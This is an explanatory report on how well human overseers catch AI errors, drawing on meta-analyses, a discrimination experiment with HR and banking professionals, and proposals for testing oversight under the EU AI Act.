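The largest body of evidence on combining people and AI comes from experiments that measured each alone and then together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 of these experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two average performances, measured in standard deviations.

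Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, with a plausible range of −0.39 to −0.07). Adding AI improved performance where people were better (*g* = 0.46), but adding people reduced performance where AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

Two tasks from one study illustrate the difference. The study used the same interface and an AI of the same accuracy for both:

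| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. People who could barely tell a fake review from a real one had little basis for overruling the AI.

A little algebra shows why overseeing an accurate system is difficult. Let *a* be the share of cases the AI gets right, *c* the share of its errors that the overseer corrects, and *s* the share of its right answers that the overseer spoils. The accuracy after review is

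$$a + (1-a)\,c - a\,s$$

so review improves accuracy only if

$$(1-a)\,c > a\,s$$

Suppose an overseer corrects half of the AI's errors, which is better than many people managed in the experiments on automation bias:

| AI's accuracy | Errors corrected per 1,000 cases | Share of right answers the overseer can spoil before accuracy falls |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 135 | 18% |
| 95% | 25 | 2.6% |
| 99% | 5 | 0.5% |

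If a system is 99 percent accurate and all errors matter equally, an overseer who overrides one in every 100 correct answers does more harm than good.

However, the law does not treat all errors equally. An overseer who delays ten harmless insulin doses to stop one fatal dose is worth having, even though total errors rise. The pooled experiments measured average performance, mostly on tasks chosen for the laboratory, so they are weak evidence about rare disasters. They are much better evidence that adding a person to a good system does not always improve it.

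Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Almost none of these studies were in the first analysis. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). They again did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35, with a plausible range of −0.52 to −0.18). Only 171 results allowed this second comparison, because most experiments never tested the AI by itself. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, but the agreement with the earlier analysis makes it unlikely that the agents' mistakes explain the finding.

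### Overseeing a system that discriminates

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested whether human overseers prevent discrimination. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or played a game in which they could repay borrowed money.

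About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate. They also showed how much weight it gave each characteristic, so its preference for men was visible on the screen.

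The professionals followed the generic AI as often as the fair one. Without AI, they had favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women with the generic AI. The fair AI did not remove their bias based on nationality.

But the professionals did not follow either AI closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, so Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The AI still affected the overall outcome, because a small influence in the same direction adds up over many decisions. In a University of Washington hiring experiment, described in HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, people's choices reflected the bias of simulated AI advice.

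The payment scheme makes the Joint Research Centre's result less surprising. Participants earned more if the applicant they chose performed well, and the generic AI predicted performance more accurately than the fair one (about 91 percent against 85, though the researchers did not test either on new data). Anyone who rejected the generic AI's advice on principle could therefore expect to earn less. This limits what the study can show about whether people recognise discrimination, but the incentive is realistic for a workplace. In interviews afterwards, participants said that they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness.

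The Commission's summary, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025), concludes that oversight by individuals is not enough. It recommends clear guidance on when to override the AI, and continuous monitoring of the results. Monitoring is particularly important because nobody who sees only 12 pairs of applicants can detect a slight preference for men.

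### Warnings, explanations and deciding first

Article 14 implies that overseers will do better if they know about automation bias and can interpret the output, but the evidence that warnings help is weak. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment were given a specific warning and were no more wary of the generic AI than of the fair one. No group used the generic AI without a warning, so the warning may have had some effect. But the students in Skitka's study had also been warned, and they still followed most of the wrong instructions.

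Evidence on whether explanations help is mixed. In the 2024 pooled analysis, neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference to how well people and AI did together. In the 2026 analysis, people gained more from AI when it gave explanations. However, that gain is measured against people working alone, so it could appear simply because explanations led people to follow an AI that was usually right, and it does not show that they caught more of its errors. The Parliament Magazine article describes its writers' own experiment, in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even after an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of practice.

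A third approach makes people think before they can accept the AI's answer. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three such designs in an experiment with 199 people. One required people to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, one made them wait for it, and one showed it only on request. Taken together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than simple explanations did, but did not eliminate it. People disliked the designs that worked best, and the benefit went mainly to those who enjoy hard thinking.

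Later work suggests that deciding first makes people rely less on the AI but no better at telling when it is wrong. In 2022, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI. Those who had to record a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. In the formula above, deciding first raises both *c* and *s*, so it should help when the overseer is good at the task and hurt when the AI is much better. Surprisingly, it did not make the radiologists slower.

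Dividing the work between people and AI may be more promising than any of these. In the 2026 pooled analysis, results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though Vaccaro and colleagues caution that other features of those experiments might explain this. The Swedish mammography trial partly divided the work this way, since AI decided how many radiologists read each image. Article 14 permits such arrangements, but most of the abilities it lists are those a person needs to review a machine's output.

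The Act also barely addresses whether anyone would want that job. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) compares the Act with four conditions for effective oversight: an overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own conduct, and the right intentions. The Act deals mainly with the first two. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), small groups of experts had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline cases, where their judgement made a difference.

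### Measuring oversight

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check compliance. An auditor can work through a checklist, confirming that the system has a stop button and that overseers have been trained. Or someone can test whether overseers detect bad outputs and override them correctly. A checklist is cheap, but an auditor using one could approve oversight that does not work. Testing costs much more, requires expertise in experiments, and may need repeating whenever the system or the staff change.

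A non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), recommends that providers build in a "forced error" mode for testing, which deliberately produces some wrong outputs. In one example, a system proposes an unsuitable insulin dose, and the doctor has to notice it and enter the right one. The guide also recommends that systems log both what the AI proposed and what the person finally did.

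AESIA would allow forced errors only in test environments, because a planted error in live use could harm someone. This precaution is sensible, but people who know they are being tested will probably be more alert, and a short test is likely to contain far more errors than ordinary work does. Because people miss fewer errors when errors are common (the prevalence effect), such a test would make overseers look better than they are. Where software can intercept a planted error before it takes effect, as in Anthropic's study of dangerous commands, testing during normal work would give a more accurate result.

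Logs of overrides are useful only if someone also establishes who was right. Suppose two overseers each review 1,000 outputs, 50 of which are wrong, and each overrides 50:

| | First overseer | Second overseer |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors corrected | 40 | 5 |
| Right answers spoiled | 10 | 45 |
| Errors left after review | 20 | 90 |

Both have an override rate of 5 percent, but the first removes more than half of the errors and the second nearly doubles them. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could also examine the time recorded for each decision. Very short times are good evidence of inattention, but long ones are weak evidence of attention, because the person may have been doing something else.

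Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and they distinguish three levels of it. A radiologist corrects one report, a developer looks for a decline in performance across thousands, and a compliance officer can require the developer to retrain the system. Checking across many cases matters most for faults like the slight preference for men, which cannot be seen in a single case.

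They also provide a template for recording who oversees what, and with what information and powers. When they tried it on a hiring system, they found that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. The template helps find gaps in a plan, but filling it in does not show that anyone catches errors.

### What would count as proof

Walter (2023) argued while the Act was still a draft that it should rely on human overseers only where there is proof that they prevent harm in the case at hand. A regulator could put this into practice by asking the provider or deployer for four results:

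- the share of planted errors that overseers catch, with errors about as rare as in real use
- the share of correct outputs that they wrongly override
- the harm that remains with the overseer in place, compared with the system running alone
- evidence that overseers have the time and authority to act, such as their caseloads and what happened after past overrides.

Measuring the detection rate takes time. If overseers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 66 to 90 percent. With one planted error per 100 cases, an overseer who reviews 100 cases a day would need 50 working days to encounter 50 errors, and a team of ten would need a week. A large bank could easily do this. For small firms, the provider could run the test with overseers from several customers, although differences in workload would make the result less reliable for any one customer.

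Some decisions have no agreed right answer, as the hiring example showed. Testers can still insert errors that everyone would agree are wrong, such as a rejection based on a misread degree certificate, and check whether overseers notice them. This would not measure whether overseers recognise subtler unfairness, so a regulator would have to look for that in the combined results.

The regulator would also have to decide what happens after a bad test result. The evidence on warnings gives little reason to expect that more training would help much. A better rule would be not to count the overseer as a safeguard in the system's risk assessment until a new test shows improvement. The provider would then have to make the system safe enough without that person, or restrict what it is allowed to do.
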